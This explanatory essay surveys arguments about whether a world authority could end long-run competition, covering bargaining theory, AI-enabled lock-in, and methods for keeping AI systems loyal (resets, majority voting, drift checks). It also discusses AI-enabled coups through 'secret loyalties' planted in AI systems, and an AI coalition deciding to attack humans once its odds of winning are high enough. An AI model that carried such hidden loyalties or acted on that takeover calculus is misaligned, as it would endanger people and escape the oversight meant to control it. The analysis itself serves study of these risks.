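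**Defence.** The Andaman islanders in the Indian Ocean could go on foraging until ships could reach them, because no farmers could take their land. Something similar might happen in space, because the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other in tens of billions of years. Those who want to live less competitively could compete hard until they were safe and then stop, if they were willing to wait. Assadi considers it unclear whether technology will favour defence.

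He gives no probabilities of his own, but shows how to combine a reader's. If an evolutionary future is certain without any of the three conditions, then

$$P(E) \ge P(\text{no } G)\; P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } G)\; P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } G, \text{no } C)$$

where $E$ is an evolutionary future, $G$ a world government, $C$ strong coordination and $D$ a strong defensive advantage. Someone who gives these three failures chances of 60%, 70% and 80% has to accept at least a 34% chance of an evolutionary future. Getting the bound below 1% would take, for example, 79% confidence in each condition, even assuming that the ones before it had failed. The calculation leaves out human extinction and AI takeover, which would lower the overall figure. It is also only a lower bound, because a world government might exist and still do nothing about competition.

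### Agreements that rivals can check and keep

Assadi thinks technology could help most with coordination. Some agreements fail because people misjudge the consequences of refusing, as the leaders who began the First World War may have done. AI assistants could help people judge those consequences better. Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, Assadi says other obstacles would stop even perfectly rational parties from agreeing.

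Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. A war would cost each of them 10, and both know that the first country would win 60% of the time. Fighting is then worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, so both prefer any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 to war. If each instead believes it would win 75% of the time, each demands at least 65, and no division can satisfy both.

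Sharing information could solve this, but it can also expose weaknesses. For example, the United States would find it hard to prove that its nuclear weapons could survive a surprise attack without revealing details that make them easier to attack. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day help. Reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader really is.

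Even after the countries agree on a division, the first country may use its new territory to grow stronger and then demand more. To prevent this, each side could hand over a deposit that it loses if it cheats. This works if the chance of detection multiplied by the deposit exceeds the gain from cheating. If cheating gains 100 and inspectors catch 80% of cheats, the deposit has to be more than 125. But a deposit can't deter a country that expects to end up ruling the world, because it could then take the deposit back.

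A more speculative idea is for rivals to jointly build robots that enforce their treaty. A 2015 programming contest shows how this could go wrong. Contestants wrote software for an imaginary nuclear inspection, and their code had to look harmless to expert judges. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

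Assadi isn't convinced that advanced AI systems could solve the problem by showing each other their code, as some people expect. Systems like today's neural networks may understand their own workings little better than people understand their brains. Technology could also make deception easier.

Agreement would be easier if people came to want the same things. Assadi suggests that better social science might settle political disputes that are really about facts, and that careful moral reflection might lead people to similar values, but does not predict either.

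### How long an institution could last

A single world authority that lasted a century would only postpone the competition. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of collapse below about one in 1.4 million.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make such stability possible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Governments have fallen because foreigners invaded, leaders died, or soldiers and officials changed sides. A world authority would have no foreign enemies, and it could replace its soldiers and officials with AI systems that shared its goals and did not age or change sides.

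Copying the goals exactly isn't enough to preserve them, because an AI system that learns can come to interpret them differently. An institution could store an early version of the system and start it afresh whenever a hard case came up. It could also reset its other systems to a tested state as often as their work allowed, and have less experienced systems supervise those that had learned a lot.

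The institution could also ask several systems and follow the majority. If each has an independent 1% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of a group of five have drifted is about 1 in 100,000. With eleven, it is about 1 in 2 billion. But the chances might not be independent, because a persuasive argument might change every copy in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues suggest presenting the facts to different copies in different orders and checking whether their judgments differ. A sufficiently cautious institution could avoid the troublesome topic and, in the extreme case, stop progress in philosophy and technology.

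To stop anyone from overthrowing it, the institution might assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about \$10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about \$700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If that continued, the annual cost after ten years would be between \$117 trillion and \$2.3 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues think that much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it prevented people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

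They are more confident that an institution could preserve information and survive disasters than that it could keep AI systems loyal. They think a society could probably stay stable for a trillion years, unless it meets aliens.

This argument gives good reason to think that a single world authority could hold back evolution for a very long time. But it assumes that people have learned to give AI systems the intended goals and that the authority already has uncontested military and economic power, so it doesn't show how to reach that position safely. The authority could also remain stable without making every decision permanent, for example by protecting democratic voting and letting voters change everything else.

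### Tyranny and decay

The same methods would preserve either a democracy or a tyranny. Bostrom points out that when one country adopts a ruinous policy, others can overtake it, people can leave, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. None of this would work under a bad singleton, though a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, similarly argues that a totalitarian world state could stop developing without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help its rulers, since avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes threaten them.

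A tyrant might be able to take power without defeating the world's armies. *Here Are The Pathways* describes AI-enabled coups, including some that rely on "secret loyalties", which are hidden instructions for AI systems to benefit a particular person or group. Investigators could audit systems for such loyalties. The idea of secret loyalties is recent and has had little empirical testing, but it is a serious objection to placing an army or a police force under copies of one system.

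Hanson (2021), in *Will World Government Rot?*, worries that a world government could decay. Large software systems become so tangled that people eventually replace them. Laws become more complex, older companies grow more slowly, and empires fall. Industries with very few firms innovate less. Whole biospheres and competitive industries, by contrast, keep improving. If global government is more like a company than a biosphere, putting everything under it could make the whole world decay.

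Hanson raises this only as a question. The old companies in his examples may decline because age itself damages them or because younger rivals do better. The second cause wouldn't apply to a world government, which would have no younger rivals. He also asks whether keeping a world government simple and modular would be enough to avoid decay. That design would suit the minimal kind of singleton that Bostrom describes.

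In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson has nearly the opposite worry. He once proposed a form of government called futarchy, in which voters choose goals and betting markets help choose policies to achieve them. If it worked well, it might make a world government competent enough to last. A government that aimed to preserve itself and keep residents comfortable could then block every rival while humanity slowly died out. The methods in *AGI and Lock-in* might prevent the decay that would otherwise bring such a government down.

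Hanson prefers to keep power divided. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he expects many organisations to supply many AI systems, with law and competition pushing them to behave well. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that a single AI that conquered everything would be less likely than a world of AIs to respect the property of humans who were no longer useful. This fits the earlier argument that AI systems that trade need courts.

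In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith doubts that laws would still protect people from violence if AI systems held most of the hard power. Divided power protects humans only if some of the powerful parties have a reason to defend them. Divided power also allows the competition to continue, and Hanson's own model of space colonisation predicts enormous waste when nobody is in charge. Hanson seems willing to accept that waste to avoid a permanent mistake.

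### The struggle to create it

Trying to end the competition could cause its worst violence. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton (a single world authority) by force would be especially dangerous if several opponents had significant power, and that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

The stability that makes a singleton attractive also makes losing the contest worse. Suppose a country thinks it has a 30% chance of winning a war today, but expects a rival to gain permanent control of the world within ten years. Fighting now may look better than waiting to lose everything for good, whereas the country might have kept the peace if the rival were only growing richer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, this corresponds to the highest level of enmity, at which teams take the greatest risks.

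A voluntary singleton would avoid much of this danger, but governments may not want one until something terrible has happened. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. But he treats whether anyone should promote one now as a separate question, because a singleton would reduce some risks and increase others, including the risk of a permanent oppressive regime.

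### Agreement through abundance

Rivals might not need a ruler if peace made all of them rich enough. Assadi cites a 2018 talk by Eric Drexler, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, for the idea that greater wealth makes more bargains acceptable. Suppose two parties could increase the world's total resources a thousandfold by cooperating, and each was assured of half. Each would then have 500 times today's total. Seizing the other half could at most double a party's share, and a party that tried and failed might lose nearly everything.

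Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on how much a party values additional resources. Let $u(x)$ be the value it places on having $x$ times today's total, and suppose that a loser keeps 1% of today's total. Fighting for everything is better than a secure half if the chance of winning is above

$$\frac{u(500) - u(0.01)}{u(1000) - u(0.01)}$$

Without growth, 500 becomes 0.5 and 1,000 becomes 1. The table gives the chance of winning above which a party would prefer to fight.

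| How value depends on resources | Without growth | After thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit is worth the same, $u = x$ | 49% | 50% |
| Every doubling is worth the same, $u = \ln x$ | 85% | 94% |
| The party is satisfied sooner, $u = -1/x$ | 99% | 99.999% |

Abundance does not deter a party in the top row, such as an AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible or an agent that wants only to expand. In the middle row, growth helps only because the loser keeps 1% of the original total. If the loser kept 1% of the larger total, the figure would stay at 85%. Drexler's argument is strongest for parties that are satisfied with relatively few resources.

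Most people seem to be like that. Ben Garfinkel, whom Assadi quotes, notes that prosperity makes a neighbour more tempting to rob but also makes the robber's own life more comfortable. He argues from empirical evidence that people become satisfied quickly enough for the second effect to outweigh the first. Assadi replies that this is a fact about present human psychology and could change. Competition itself might change it by favouring agents that are never satisfied.

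The half must also be secure. If a party in the middle row thinks its share has only a 50% chance of lasting, a 47% chance of winning is enough to make it fight. Even wealthy parties would still need the methods Assadi describes for checking and enforcing agreements, particularly if one party might later outgrow the other. They must also believe that the growth will come.

Finally, the argument applies only to parties that have some chance of resisting an attack. An AI coalition in the middle row would attack if it had more than a 94% chance of defeating humans, so humans would need at least a 6% chance of stopping it. If AI systems are satisfied with less, as in the bottom row, a chance of 1 in 100,000 would be enough. Humans would therefore get better terms by making the agreement before AI systems could easily defeat them.
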